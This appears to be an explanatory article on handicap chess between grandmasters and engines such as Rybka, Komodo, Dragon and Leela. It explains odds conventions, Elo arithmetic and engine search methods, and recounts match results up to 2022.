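# Handicap chess between grandmasters and engines, from Komodo to the Leela odds networks

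## Handicap chess and how engines choose moves

In handicap chess, or chess at odds, the stronger player accepts an agreed disadvantage before the first move. Usually that player starts without a pawn or a piece, or lets the opponent make several moves in a row. The practice flourished in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when people played chess for money and masters needed a way to tempt amateurs to bet. François-André Philidor, the eighteenth-century French master, gave odds in the vast majority of his games. Players also ranked one another by handicap. A "rook player", for example, was someone who needed a rook's start against a master. The custom faded as the standard of play rose and masters came to judge chess by the ideal of best play on both sides, which made games that began with one side already losing a poor fit.

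Computers revived handicap chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, and programs for ordinary computers later passed that level. Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, wrote that matches on equal terms between humans and engines had been too one-sided to interest anyone for more than twenty years, but that games at odds had not. A handicap makes the result uncertain again. It also puts the engine in positions its designers did not have in mind, many of them lost against correct play, where strength in normal chess does not guarantee good play.

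### The usual odds

The odds giver is the side that starts with the disadvantage, which in these matches is always the engine. The smallest material handicap is a pawn, traditionally the f-pawn, which stands in front of the king's bishop. Removing any other pawn opens a line for a piece behind it, which partly compensates the odds giver. At "pawn and move" the odds giver plays Black without the f-pawn, so the opponent also moves first. At "pawn and two moves" the opponent begins with two moves in a row. At exchange odds the odds giver lacks a rook and the opponent lacks a knight, a handicap roughly equal to pawn and move. The larger handicaps, in increasing order, are a missing knight, a missing rook, "queen for knight" (the odds giver lacks a queen and the opponent a knight) and a missing queen.

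Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster and co-author of the engine Komodo, published a scale of handicaps in 2024. Its figures are engine evaluations, that is, estimates of the receiver's advantage in pawns:

| Odds | Advantage of the receiver |
|---|---|
| Two moves in a row at the start | 0.48 |
| Pawn (White's f-pawn) | 0.71 |
| Pawn and move | 1.20 |
| Pawn and two moves | 1.59 |
| Knight | 2.81 |
| Rook | 3.70 |
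| Queen for knight | 5.21 |
| Queen | 7.95 |

A rook is valued at less than four pawns here, though beginners learn that it is worth five. The textbook values suit the endgame, and a rook is worth less at the start of a game because it has little to do.

The value of a handicap depends on who is playing. Kaufman, rated about 2400, reckoned in 2008 that he could give a knight to a student rated about 1800 and have an even game. He thought an extra knight was only a slight edge between average eight-year-olds, because children lose pieces all the time.

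### Ratings and clocks

Those numbers are Elo ratings. On the Elo scale the gap between two players predicts the score between them. If one player stands $D$ points above the other, the expected score per game, with a draw as half a point, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}.$$

Reversing the formula converts a score into a rating gap. If an engine scores 7.5 points from ten games, or 0.75 per game, then $D = 400 \log_{10}(0.75/0.25)$, which is about 191 points. If its opponents had an average rating of 2500, the engine's performance rating, the level its results imply, is about 2691. Ten games give only a rough estimate, because one more point would have raised the performance rating by about 110.

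FIDE, the international chess federation, generally requires a rating of 2500 for the grandmaster title, 2400 for International Master and 2300 for FIDE Master. Ratings from different lists are not directly comparable, because each list covers only its own pool of players. According to the FAQ of Leela Chess Zero, the engine at the centre of the later matches, its training chart assigns zero to the first network of each run, so those ratings are not comparable even between runs.

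A time control such as 3'+2" gives each player three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for every move. Over sixty moves that comes to five minutes, or five seconds a move. At 15'+10", each player has 25 minutes for sixty moves. Blitz games last a few minutes, rapid games ten minutes to an hour, and classical games longer.

Blitz favours the engine, which can examine thousands of positions in five seconds, while a human barely has time to check one idea for a blunder. *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (Leela Chess Zero, 2023) suggests adding 50 Elo to a player's assumed accuracy for each doubling of thinking time. By that rule, the step from 3'+2" to 15'+10", a factor of five, is worth about 115 points to the human. Engines also benefit from more time, but they seldom need more than a few seconds to find the short tactics that decide blitz games. Kaufman puts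 the effect of time higher, and estimates that two players who need a given handicap in slow classical chess need about twice as much in three-minute blitz. A grandmaster's loss at 3'+2" is therefore weak evidence of how the same grandmaster would do with an hour on the clock.

### How an alpha-beta engine picks a move

Komodo and Stockfish, two of the strongest engines of the past fifteen years, both use alpha-beta search. This search needs an evaluation function, which scores a position in pawns. For decades programmers wrote this function by hand, with points for material, king safety and so on; newer versions of both engines use a small neural network instead. The engine looks ahead by trying each of its moves, each reply, and each answer to that reply, then scoring the positions at the end of these lines. Each position it examines is called a node. The engine then works backwards from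 the scores, selecting the best move for the side to move at every turn.

Suppose the engine has two moves. After the first, the opponent has two replies, which lead to scores of +0.5 and −3.0 for the engine. After the second, the replies lead to −1.0 and −1.2. The engine judges each move by the opponent's best reply, so it values the first at −3.0 and the second at −1.2, and plays the second. Alpha-beta reaches the same choice with less work. Once the engine knows that the second move guarantees −1.2, it can reject the first as soon as it finds the reply worth −3.0, and skip any remaining replies. The calculation is the same whether that reply is an obvious capture or a quiet move that hardly any human would find.

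### How Leela picks a move

Leela Chess Zero (Leela, or Lc0) is an open-source engine that applies the methods of AlphaZero, a program that Google's DeepMind presented in 2017. Gary Linscott, a co-author of Stockfish, started the project, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*. Leela's neural network takes in a position and outputs a policy and a value. The policy assigns each legal move a probability, as a first guess at which move is best. The value is an estimate of the game's result.

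Since July 2019 that value has consisted of three probabilities, for a win, a draw and a loss (WDL). Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains the change. When scores are given in pawns, the effect of a one-pawn increase depends on the starting score. An increase from 0 to 1 leaves the weaker side with a position it can usually hold, one from 1 to 2 usually makes the position lost, and one from 10 to 11 changes nothing. An expected score is more regular, but it hides the difference between a quiet position and a wild one. The post compares two draws between Leela and Stockfish in an engine championship. In one, Stockfish's evaluation was 0.0 from move 22 onwards, while Leela's estimated probability of a draw stayed below 50% until move 50. In the other, Leela's output indicated a dead draw from early on.

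The distinction matters a lot for an engine that starts a piece down. A position with a 5% chance of a win and a 10% chance of a draw has an expected score of 0.10, and so does one with no chance of a win and a 20% chance of a draw.

Leela's search, PUCT (short for "predictor plus upper confidence bound applied to trees"), builds its tree of positions one node at a time. Each visit starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the tree does not yet contain. The network evaluates that position, and the search averages the new value into every position along the path. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, gives the rule that selects a move at each step, taken from the AlphaGo Zero paper. In position $s$ the search follows the move $a$ with the largest sum

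$$Q(s,a) + U(s,a), \qquad U(s,a) = c_{\text{puct}}\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}.$$

- $Q(s,a)$ is the average of the network's values $V$ for all positions that the search has reached through move $a$. It runs from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win) for the side to move in $s$.
- $P(s,a)$ is the policy probability of move $a$.
- $N(s,a)$ is the number of visits that move $a$ has received so far, and $N(s)$ is the total for all the moves in $s$ together.
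- $c_{\text{puct}}$ is a constant that sets how much weight exploration gets.

The term $U$ is a bonus for moves that the policy favours and the search has so far neglected; it shrinks as visits accumulate. The technical wiki of Leela Chess Zero prints the figures for a search of the starting position after 831 completed visits. Four of the twenty possible first moves looked like this, with visits still under way in brackets:

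| Move | Visits | P | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.e4 | 128 (63) | 10.0% | 0.058 | 0.051 | 0.109 |
| 1.d4 | 81 (36) | 7.9% | 0.041 | 0.066 | 0.107 |
| 1.Na3 | 14 (4) | 3.4% | −0.060 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| 1.g4 | 11 (2) | 2.8% | −0.088 | 0.196 | 0.109 |

The sums in the last column are almost equal because the rule always sends the next visit to the move with the highest sum. That move is currently 1.Na3, which is a poor move. The visit counts show the engine's preference, and when time runs out it plays the move with the most visits, here 1.e4.

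On the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side. Strong replies receive a growing share of the visits, so the average moves towards the value after the best reply. The two moves from the alpha-beta example show the effect, with scores still in pawns. If only three visits in ten have gone to the reply worth −3.0, the first move averages −0.55 and looks better than the second, at about −1.1. If nine in ten have gone there, the first move averages −2.65 and looks far worse. A short search therefore gives some weight to the opponent's mistakes, and a long one removes most of that weight. Joshi's search-contempt later changed this behaviour.

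### Lost positions and misplay

Chess has no dice or hidden cards, so every position is a win, a draw or a loss under perfect play. A position is objectively lost if every move loses against perfect play. Endgame tablebases list the result under perfect play for every position with at most seven pieces, including kings and pawns. *Road to Perfection* (2021), a paper on Leela and these tablebases, names Syzygy and Gaviota as free and widely used sets.

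Tablebases cannot cover a game that begins with about thirty pieces, so the claim that knight odds are lost is a judgement, though no strong player disputes it. The smaller handicaps are less clear. Leela and Stockfish now both use +1.00 to mean a 50% chance of winning, which is roughly the value of one missing pawn at the start. Kaufman holds that White does not have a winning advantage with two moves in a row but does with three. Pawn odds are therefore near the border between a draw and a loss, while knight, rook and queen odds are well past it.

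If every move loses, no move can be a mistake in the ordinary sense of turning a better result into a worse one. An engine can "misplay" a lost position only by choosing moves that make a fallible opponent less likely to go wrong. Suppose one move leads to a dull ending in which the opponent must find twenty easy moves, with a 99% chance of finding each. The opponent then wins about 82% of the time. Another move leads to a sharp attack that loses sooner, but only if the opponent finds five difficult replies, with a 90% chance of finding each. The opponent then wins about 59% of the time, so the second move is much better against this opponent, even though both moves lose against a perfect player.

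The ranking of moves depends on the opponent, so an engine needs some model of that opponent to get it right. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors, where a player who picks each option at random with equal probability is safe against everybody but gains no advantage over an opponent who plays rock too often. Cohen's *How To Use AI To Get Better At Chess* recommends tricky moves in objectively lost positions and criticizes Stockfish for suggesting lines that suit a player of its own strength. Leela's Contempt setting, added in 2023, provides a simple opponent model by evaluating positions as if the opponent were weaker than the engine.

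### What Leela learned from

A network's training distribution is the range of positions it learned from and how often each kind occurred. Leela's came from self-play. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 training* (2018), a network with random weights first plays more or less random games against itself. The training program then adjusts the weights so that the policy better predicts the good moves and the value better predicts the results. The improved network plays the next batch of games. In one of the 2018 runs, each batch had 32,000 games. Nobody supplies any chess knowledge beyond the rules, and Leela Chess Zero's *Why Zero* adds that this excludes even the idea that more pieces are better than fewer.

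In such games both sides have the same strength and begin with the same pieces. The developers want variety, so they add randomness to training games, and the engine sometimes plays a move other than the most visited one. If it chose moves in proportion to their visits in the search above, it would open with 1.g4 about once in 76 games. Some of the random moves lose a piece for nothing, but mostly in the middle of a game, after both sides have moved their pieces and exchanged some.

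Two players can reach the starting position without White's queen's knight from the normal start only if White gives the knight away and both sides then return their other pieces to their original squares, for example by 1.Nc3 Nf6 2.Ne4 Nxe4 3.Nf3 Nf6 4.Ng1 Ng8. The project's account of its training gives no count of piece-down positions, so their rarity is an inference from the procedure, but it is a safe inference for positions like this one.

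Some of Leela's training games began from positions other than the normal one. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) announced that training could start on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank. Later that year Corbit (2020), in *Fixing the LC0 imbalance defect*, asked on a computer-chess forum whether games from unbalanced openings would cure a weakness in Leela's play. Dietrich Kappe, who trained networks of his own, answered that at least two runs had already tried other openings and starting positions, and that the opening books had not seemed to help. The thread was about ordinary engine chess, not play at odds. Chess960 gives both sides all their pieces, and opening books rarely leave one side a knight short, so neither would have taught the network much about starting a game without a knight.

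## 2007 to 2016: pawn, exchange and move odds, up to Nakamura against Komodo

Before Leela, grandmasters played handicap games against alpha-beta engines, at first mostly Rybka, written by International Master Vasik Rajlich. Kaufman joined the Rybka team at the start of 2007 and later moved to Komodo. In *The Dzindzi – Rybka 3 Handicap Match*, Kaufman (2008) recalled his goal of having Rybka one day successfully give pawn and move to a grandmaster in a serious match.

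He raised the odds in steps. In March 2007 Rybka played eight games as White against Jaan Ehlvest, with a different pawn missing in each. Joel Benjamin then received the same odds with Rybka as Black in half the games, and Roman Dzindzichashvili with Rybka as Black in all of them. In July 2008 Dzindzichashvili received true pawn and move odds, meaning that Rybka played Black without its f7 pawn in every game. Rybka won one game and drew three.

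The table lists the main pawn and exchange matches up to the week in which Komodo met Hikaru Nakamura. The engine's score comes first.

| Date | Match | Odds | Time control | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2007 | Rybka–Ehlvest | One pawn, Rybka White | 45'+10" | 5.5–2.5 |
| August 2007 | Rybka–Benjamin | One pawn, alternating colours | 60'+30" | 4.5–3.5 |
| Early 2008 | Rybka–Dzindzichashvili | One pawn, Rybka Black | 45'+10" | 4–4 |
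| July 2008 | Rybka–Dzindzichashvili | Pawn and move | 30'+20" | 2.5–1.5 |
| September 2008 | Rybka–Milov | Pawn and move (2 games) | 90'+30" | 0.5–1.5 |
| | | Exchange (4 games) | | 1.5–2.5 |
| August 2015 | Komodo–Neuman | Pawns c2 and f2 (5 games) | 45'+15" | 1–4 |
| | | Pawn and move (1 game) | | 1–0 |
| August 2015 | Komodo–Petr | Pawn a2 and one other, not f2 | 45'+15" | 4.5–1.5 |
| September 2015 | Komodo–Movsesian | Pawn and move (4 games) | 45'+15" | 3–1 |
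| | | Exchange (2 games) | | 1.5–0.5 |
| January 2016 | Komodo–Mikhalevski | Pawn and two moves; exchange; two pawns, not f2 | 45'+15" | 5–1 |

Rybka also played Benjamin in January 2008 with no material handicap, but draws counted as wins for him. According to *The Year 2007 in Review*, Rybka won six games and drew two. Benjamin had done better with an extra pawn, coming within a point of an even match.

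Rybka's win over Dzindzichashvili was closer than it looks. In one of the draws, his advantage grew to two pawns and he had a certain win, but he waited a move too long and Rybka blocked the position. Short of time, he offered a draw. When Kaufman had Rybka play on from the final position at three seconds a move, White won.

Vadim Milov, rated 2705, had much more time on his clock and had prepared for the match, which he won 4.5 to 3.5. Rybka scored 1.5 points in the two games of normal chess but won none of the six at material odds. In its loss at pawn and move, the position closed early, and Milov built up an attack on the side where he had the extra pawn while Rybka made waiting moves. In *The Milov vs. Rybka Handicap Match*, Kaufman (2008) saw this as a general fault in Rybka, which often closed the position when behind in material to make a draw more likely. That may be sensible against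 another engine, but against a human it removes the tactics in which the engine is strongest.

Rybka already had a setting to counter this kind of caution, also called contempt but much simpler than Leela's later version. At the value of 50 that Kaufman used against Milov, the engine scores a draw as half a pawn worse than equality, so it plays on in slightly inferior positions. Kaufman later thought he should have set it higher.

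The match also exposed a flaw in the exchange handicap. White could not castle queenside without the a1 rook, but Milov, with no knight on b8, could do so quickly and did in two games. In the Komodo matches, the human's rook therefore started on b8, so neither player could castle queenside.

### Komodo in 2015

By 2015 Kaufman was working on Komodo. His team wanted to find out "which odds are good and which aren't", he told Peter Doggers in *Komodo vs Humanity*. The first test was against the Czech grandmaster Petr Neuman, rated 2464, who received odds of two pawns, including the f-pawn. He drew two games and then won three in a row by playing solidly and trading pieces. Komodo's team changed the odds for later matches.

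Kaufman wrote in 2008 that pawn and move was a substantial handicap, but not so large that a strong player could win just by trading pieces, as he could at knight odds. Each trade removes a piece the engine could have used to complicate the game and makes the extra material count for more. With only an extra pawn, however, a player who trades everything may end up in a drawn endgame.

Sergey Movsesian, rated 2658 and ranked tenth in the world in 2009, was a stronger opponent. In *Komodo vs. Movsesian*, a thread on a computer-chess forum, Kaufman (2015) predicted that Komodo would score evenly at exchange odds and finish one point behind at pawn and move. Komodo instead won 4.5 to 1.5 without losing a game. Movsesian told Doggers that he was in time trouble in almost every game, while some of Komodo's decisions took only seconds.

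Before that match, Kaufman tried to express the two handicaps in Elo points. He ran engine games from the handicap positions, giving the side with the advantage one minute plus one second a move and the other side thirty minutes plus thirty seconds. At pawn and move, the side with the extra pawn still scored ten wins, seven draws and one loss. That is 75%, or 191 points by the Elo formula. Kaufman put the handicap at about 640 points, so he must have counted the thirtyfold difference in time as roughly 450.

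In three of the eighteen games, White gave the extra pawn back on move three. Kaufman thought no human would do that against a much stronger player, and without those games his figure rose to 730. When he reported, the side with the rook had three wins, eight draws and one loss at exchange odds, a lead of 58 points. His round figures were 650 for pawn and move and 500 for the exchange.

These estimates are uncertain, since the sampling error alone is more than 100 points in either direction with only eighteen games. In 2008 Kaufman had put the same handicaps at about 500 and 450 points for a player rated 2700, and Jesse Gersenson, who moved the pieces for Komodo in Prague, complained that the estimate for pawn and move had gone from 450 to 650 in two weeks. Kaufman estimated that Komodo's play against Movsesian was worth about 3450 on the FIDE scale, but the values from 2008 would make the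 result nearly 120 points lower.

### The match with Nakamura

Nakamura, who would return to handicap chess in 2025 against Leela, was a much stronger opponent than any of these. He was rated 2787, and Kaufman (2016), in *Nakamura vs. Komodo*, another thread on the forum, ranked him fifth in the world in classical chess and first in blitz. He also had long experience of playing blitz against computers. In 2014 he had scored half a point in two games against Stockfish with White and an extra pawn, but Stockfish had given up the b7 and h7 pawns, which are much smaller handicaps than f7.

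Two days before the match, Komodo had beaten Victor Mikhalevski, who admitted to almost no preparation. By Kaufman's count, Komodo had played 32 games against grandmasters without a loss at odds of the exchange, pawn and one or two moves, or two pawns other than f2. He said in *Komodo Defies Odds vs Mikhalevski* that grandmasters did not find it so hard to draw at these odds, but found it "incredibly difficult to win".

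The match took place on 6 and 7 January 2016, with two games a day at 45'+15". Each game had a different handicap, and three of the four were old ones. Kaufman had grown up on stories of Paul Morphy, the American master of the 1850s, giving pawn and move to leading players, and he regarded odds as part of the heritage of chess. In the Movsesian thread he wrote that he preferred the classical handicaps wherever they were reasonable. He was not interested in giving the human more time, since everybody knows that computers think faster. Nakamura received a bonus of $200 for a draw and $600 for a win. Komodo ran on a 24-core machine with contempt set to 40.

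In the first game, played at odds of pawn and move, Komodo had Black without the f7 pawn and evaluated its position at about −1.5. Nakamura used an early queen check to force a queen trade by move six. Kaufman, whose *Chess Life* notes on the game are reprinted in ChessBase's *WSJ on odds chess match Nakamura vs Komodo* (2016), thought the trade a poor choice for a player who hoped to win, because it gave up any attack. Komodo then broke open the centre with its c-pawn, which Kaufman believed surprised Nakamura. On move 11 Nakamura developed a bishop instead of making a quiet knight move that would have kept a safe advantage, and Komodo gave up two more pawns for a strong initiative. By the end Komodo had a bishop and one pawn against three pawns, and an evaluation of +0.85.

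That evaluation was wrong. The position was a fortress, which the weaker side can hold indefinitely. Nakamura only had to move his king back and forth, Komodo could not break through without giving up its last pawn, and the game ended in a draw after 54 moves. Komodo had made the defence easier by trading its knight for Nakamura's last bishop on move 41. He would probably have held anyway, but Kaufman's comment on the trade, "Computers assume the opponent will see what they see", applies to every game at odds.

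In the second game, Komodo played White without its f2 pawn, and ChessBase gives its starting evaluation as −0.65. Mark Lefler, another of Komodo's programmers, posted the engine's log in the Nakamura thread. In the log, the evaluation was −0.33 after three opening moves played without a real search. It fell to −0.49 on moves six and seven, then rose slowly, and was 0.00 from move 23 to the end. Komodo pushed its d-pawn to the seventh rank, one step from becoming a queen, but Nakamura had a pawn just as far advanced on the other side. He checked the white king with his rook until the position repeated, and the game was drawn on move 56.

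In game 3, Komodo gave odds of the exchange, playing White without the a1 rook while Nakamura played without the b8 knight. Komodo's evaluation was −1.44 at the start and nearly −2 by move 12. Kaufman blamed Komodo's first move, 1.c4. He also explained that most endgames with a knight against a rook are lost for the side with the knight, so White has to make concessions to avoid trades. After 14 moves he expected Komodo to lose.

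Nakamura could then have captured a pawn en passant and kept a winning advantage. He advanced his a-pawn instead, probably because he overlooked that Komodo could win the rook back for a minor piece. He still stood much better, and on move 30 he sacrificed a knight to attack the king. Kaufman thought Black would probably have won from there against any human. Komodo found the defence, gave the piece back and allowed perpetual check, an endless series of checks that draws the game. Lefler's analysis on a smaller machine gave an even evaluation, 0.00, from move 30 onwards.

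In game 4, Nakamura received a four-move handicap. He had White, with pawns already on e4 and d4 and a knight on f3, and it was still his turn. Chess.com, the host, had asked for a fixed position. A free choice of four moves would also have needed a rule against an immediate mate. Kaufman rated this handicap as larger than the f2 pawn but smaller than the f7 pawn or the exchange.

Nakamura used his extra moves to gain space, whereas Kaufman would have brought out his pieces. After some slow moves and a trade of bishops, little of the head start remained by move 15. By move 20 the game looked like an ordinary King's Indian, a standard opening. Nakamura fell behind on move 22, made a serious mistake in the endgame on move 43 and resigned on move 58. Komodo won the match 2.5 to 1.5, with one win and three draws. Chess.com's *Nakamura To Play Komodo In Man-vs-Machine Chess* (2018) also records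 the match as a win for Komodo.

Kai Laskos, a regular on the forum, had predicted that Nakamura would have the most trouble with the free moves. After the match he tested the idea by playing two versions of Komodo against each other, giving less time to the one that stood in for the human. From normal openings this version was 339 Elo points weaker. Laskos then gave it either an extra pawn or a position with free moves, similar to Nakamura's. Komodo evaluated both advantages at a little over 0.9, but in 2,000 games with each, the free moves were worth 155 points and the pawn 223. Unlike an extra pawn, a lead in development fades unless the player uses it at once. An engine short of time is only a rough substitute for a grandmaster, but the result fits the way Nakamura's advantage disappeared in game 4.

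### Would preparation have helped?

In the same thread, Uri Blass disagreed that a pawn was too small a handicap for the best humans to win. He argued that grandmasters memorize normal openings and can't use that knowledge when the f7 pawn is missing, while Komodo is affected less because it can usually find good opening moves during the game. Blass assumed that Nakamura had neither memorized lines for these positions nor practised them against Komodo, and thought the bonuses were too small to make that worthwhile. He expected a better result if Nakamura had six months to prepare and was offered $600,000 for a win.

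One poster replied that the odds already gave the human a large advantage in the opening, and that Komodo would still be extremely hard to beat even if the human were playing for a million dollars a game. Laskos agreed with Blass that preparation matters more without the f7 pawn, but doubted that it would decide the match.

Kaufman's remarks partly support Blass. He had warned in 2008 that Rybka would struggle at pawn and move against a well-prepared grandmaster, because Black has only a few playable replies to 1.e4. For the same reason, he worried more about the pawn-and-move games than the exchange-odds games before the Movsesian match. After the first day of the Nakamura match, Kaufman wrote that Nakamura had "wasted much of his handicap in the opening" of game 1. Preparation could have helped Nakamura there, and perhaps in game 4.

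An opening book would have helped less in game 3, because Nakamura came out of the opening with a winning position and lost his advantage in the middlegame to threats that no book would have covered. Kaufman wrote that one draw at pawn and move left it far from clear who would win a whole match at those odds.

### How Komodo recovered the deficit

It is also unclear whether Komodo started any of these games in an objectively lost position. Kaufman had called the exchange "surely winning" for the human in 2008, when Black could still castle on both sides, and his later verdict on three free moves implies that the start of game 4 was lost too. But none of the positions was bad enough for Nakamura to win by simple means, so he had to keep finding good moves for several hours.

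When a forum member asked how many human losses in Komodo's matches came from outright blunders, Kaufman answered that very few of the grandmasters' mistakes had worsened their position by more than 1.5 pawns. Several had worsened it by about one pawn, and a great many by more than half a pawn. Three mistakes of half a pawn cancel the whole handicap at pawn and move. An engine can catch up through such mistakes by playing good moves by its usual standards, without knowing anything about its opponent, and Komodo's ordinary search was enough for that even against Nakamura. On Kaufman's later scale, a knight handicap is worth more than twice as much as pawn and move, so the human can make more of these mistakes before losing the advantage, and can shorten the game by trading pieces.

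## 2015 to 2023: knight odds, where grandmasters beat Komodo

Petr Neuman found a plan for using a large handicap five months before Nakamura met Komodo. His odds were two pawns, less than a knight, but the same plan later beat Komodo at knight odds too. *Komodo 9 odds matches against GMs* (Gersenson, 2015) describes his match against Komodo, played in Prague on 4 and 5 August. In game 1 Komodo gave up a knight on move 17 to expose Neuman's king. The attack saved the game, which was drawn on move 36 with White's queen checking from h6 and g6 in turn. Game 2 was also drawn.

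In his three wins, games 3 to 5, Neuman gave Komodo fewer chances of this kind. He set up a solid pawn structure and forced exchanges until he reached endgames where his extra pawns were enough to win. With the match decided, he wanted a harder test, so he took only pawn and move in game 6 and resigned after 34 moves.

Gersenson's article values two-pawn odds at 400 to 700 Elo points and pawn and move at 450. It lists Komodo at 3300, which is 836 points above Neuman, so Komodo should have been the favourite at both handicaps. Komodo still lost heavily at two-pawn odds. The sample is only five games, but a fixed Elo value also doesn't account for whether the human has a plan for using the handicap.

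### Smerdon and the Stonewall

Komodo played its first formal knight-odds match against a grandmaster on 10 and 11 April 2020. Its opponent was David Smerdon, an Australian grandmaster and economist, and they played six games on Chess.com with 15 minutes each plus 10 seconds a move. Smerdon had Black in every game, and Komodo alternated between starting without its b1 knight and without its g1 knight. According to Doggers, in *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds*, no grandmaster had previously received knight odds from anyone in a formal rapid match. Kaufman, in *Komodo vs GM Smerdon knight odds match*, gave Smerdon's ratings as 2508 in classical chess and 2562 in rapid, but Smerdon had not played a serious game since 2017.

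About three quarters of the people who made a prediction expected Komodo to win, though they had little evidence to judge by. In *Man vs Machine in the Time of COVID*, Smerdon named as the closest precedents two informal games in which Komodo gave a knight for a pawn. Nakamura had forced a draw by repetition in one, and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, another elite grandmaster, had lost the other badly. Smerdon put the rating gap at 900 points, which on equal terms would give Komodo more than 99% of the points. Gersenson's article values a knight at 1,100 rating points. By these figures, the human would have a 200-point rating advantage and would be expected to score about 4.6 out of six.

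Smerdon won 5–1, but he admits in *Knight Slays Dragon*, his report on the match, that it began terribly. He blundered in the opening of game 1 and gave back the extra piece, and with material level Komodo crushed him. In game 2 he traded queens as early as he could, giving up a pawn to do it. Komodo got some play with its kingside pawns, and on move 27 Smerdon used almost all his remaining time on a rook move that gave up a second pawn but forced off a pair of rooks. The endgame was then simple enough to win in time trouble. In game 3 he thought for almost a third of his total time before exchanging a fine bishop to get the queens off. He concluded that he should always simplify, even when another move was objectively stronger.

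Overnight Kaufman changed Komodo's settings to make it avoid the French Defence, which he and Smerdon both thought made the human's job much easier. Smerdon had a second closed opening ready, the Stonewall Dutch, and played it in all three games on the second day. In the Stonewall, Black puts pawns on d5, e6 and f5 and tries to keep them there. The pawns guard the e4 square, so White has trouble opening the centre.

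Smerdon had prepared by listing the positions he wanted to avoid: ones where Komodo had much more space, where the game became open and tactical straight from the opening, or where bishops were worth more than knights. The Stonewall avoids all three. It gives Black enough space, and its locked pawns obstruct bishops more than knights. A human also has fewer captures and checks to calculate, so is less likely to overlook one, and an early attack on the black king rarely works. The usual drawback is Black's light-squared bishop, which has little to do behind its own pawns. Smerdon didn't mind, because at knight odds "my bad bishop would be an extra bishop".

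The blockade in game 4 held almost to the end while the players kept exchanging pieces. Smerdon said he then relaxed too much. On move 26 of game 5 he sacrificed a pawn to trade off the queens and rooks, as he had done before, but misjudged how hard the remaining endgame would be. He found the winning plan only on move 84, when he started walking his king along White's first rank to attack the pawns from behind, and he gave mate on move 103. In game 6 Komodo set up the Stonewall formation too, with pawns on d4, e3 and f4, which removed the last tactics from the position, and Smerdon won in 85 moves. Rybka had closed the position against Milov in much the same way in 2008, and neither engine's search measured how hard a position is for a human.

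Kaufman told Doggers that a full knight seemed to be "just too much for a grandmaster" at this time control, meaning too much for the engine to give one. He reduced the handicap for a sixteen-game match with the American grandmaster Alex Lenderman. In *Komodo vs. GM Lenderman match*, Kaufman called the new odds "almost a knight" because Komodo still started without a knight but got something in return.

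### Komodo Dragon's three matches

The next version, Komodo Dragon, had a neural-network evaluation and was considerably stronger in normal chess. It played three matches against grandmasters at full knight odds, again with the engine as White. The table gives the engine's results first.

| Date | Match | Time control | Wins, draws, losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Komodo–Smerdon | 15'+10" | +1 =0 −5 | 1–5 |
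| July 2021 | Dragon–Anthony Wirig | 15'+10" | +1 =4 −4 | 3–6 |
| November 2021 | Dragon–Eugene Perelshteyn | 15'+10" | +1 =2 −3 | 2–4 |
| January 2022 | Dragon–Ben Finegold | 15'+10" | +1 =2 −3 | 2–4 |

Dragon's combined record was three wins, eight draws and ten losses. In November 2024, Marcogio9 still described this as the best result by any engine in official matches against grandmasters at these odds and this time control.

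Draws were common partly because an engine that is a piece down will always accept an early repetition at any plausible contempt setting, as Kaufman explained in Picado and Kaufman (2022), *I would like to see Komodo Dragon crush IM Rozman*. In the Wirig match, both sides had agreed to count draws as wins for Dragon, which made Dragon the official winner by 5–4.

Dragon did not use all its time in these matches. It used roughly half against Wirig, and played at blitz speed, about five seconds a move, against Perelshteyn and Finegold. Before the Perelshteyn match, Kaufman wrote in *Komodo Dragon vs. GM Perelshteyn, knight odds match* (2021) that in his simulations, more time did not help an engine that was a knight down. Uri Blass objected that Dragon would not be a knight down for the whole game, and could use the time once it had won some material back. Kaufman agreed in principle but expected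 little difference, because the human could also think while Dragon did.

The choice of knight seemed to matter more. Dragon scored 2.5 out of 5 against Wirig without the g1 knight, but only 0.5 out of 4 without the b1 knight. Kaufman attributed this to the opening when Picado asked him about it in *Komodo Dragon vs GM Wirig knight odds match* (2021). White's best chance is to open up the game with 1.e4, so that calculation matters, but Black can reply 1...d5 and recapture on d5 with the queen. This normally loses time because White's b1 knight comes out and attacks the queen. When that knight is missing, Black has a good position, and White's other first moves set fewer problems.

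Dragon also did better without the g1 knight against Perelshteyn, scoring 1.5 out of 3, compared with 0.5 out of 3 without the b1 knight. The pattern reversed against Finegold, where Dragon's only win came in a game it started without the b1 knight. Over all three matches, Dragon scored 5 out of 12 (42%) without the g1 knight and 2 out of 9 (22%) without the b1 knight. Kaufman's explanation makes sense as chess, but a gap of that size could easily be luck in 21 games.

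Weaker opponents did lose at knight odds. Dragon beat András Toth, an International Master, by 4.5–1.5, although Toth had commentated on Smerdon's match and seen how well the Stonewall worked. In early 2022 Kaufman estimated that Dragon, at knight odds, played at a level of about 2425 in rapid chess and 2275 in classical.

Dragon had meanwhile become much better at smaller handicaps. By March 2022 it had beaten Nakamura 6.5–1.5 in rapid games at two-pawn odds, as Kaufman noted in *GM Lenderman vs Dragon, two pawns and move Rapid*. In 2015 Neuman, rated more than 300 points below Nakamura's 2016 rating, had won 4–1 at two pawns. The pawns and time controls may have differed, but the change in results is too large for those differences to explain fully. A grandmaster rated about 2500 could still win with an extra knight.

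Blass also wanted to see the engine play at slower time controls. In February 2022 he proposed an over-the-board event in Israel at 90'+30", with an arbiter to prevent cheating, in which six players would choose between knight and rook odds. Kaufman was willing to take part. Komodo did play in a knight-odds event at some point before 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) mentions it as similar to the Jerusalem tournament and credits Blass with organizing and partly funding both, but gives no date or results for the earlier event.

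### How well the games support the method

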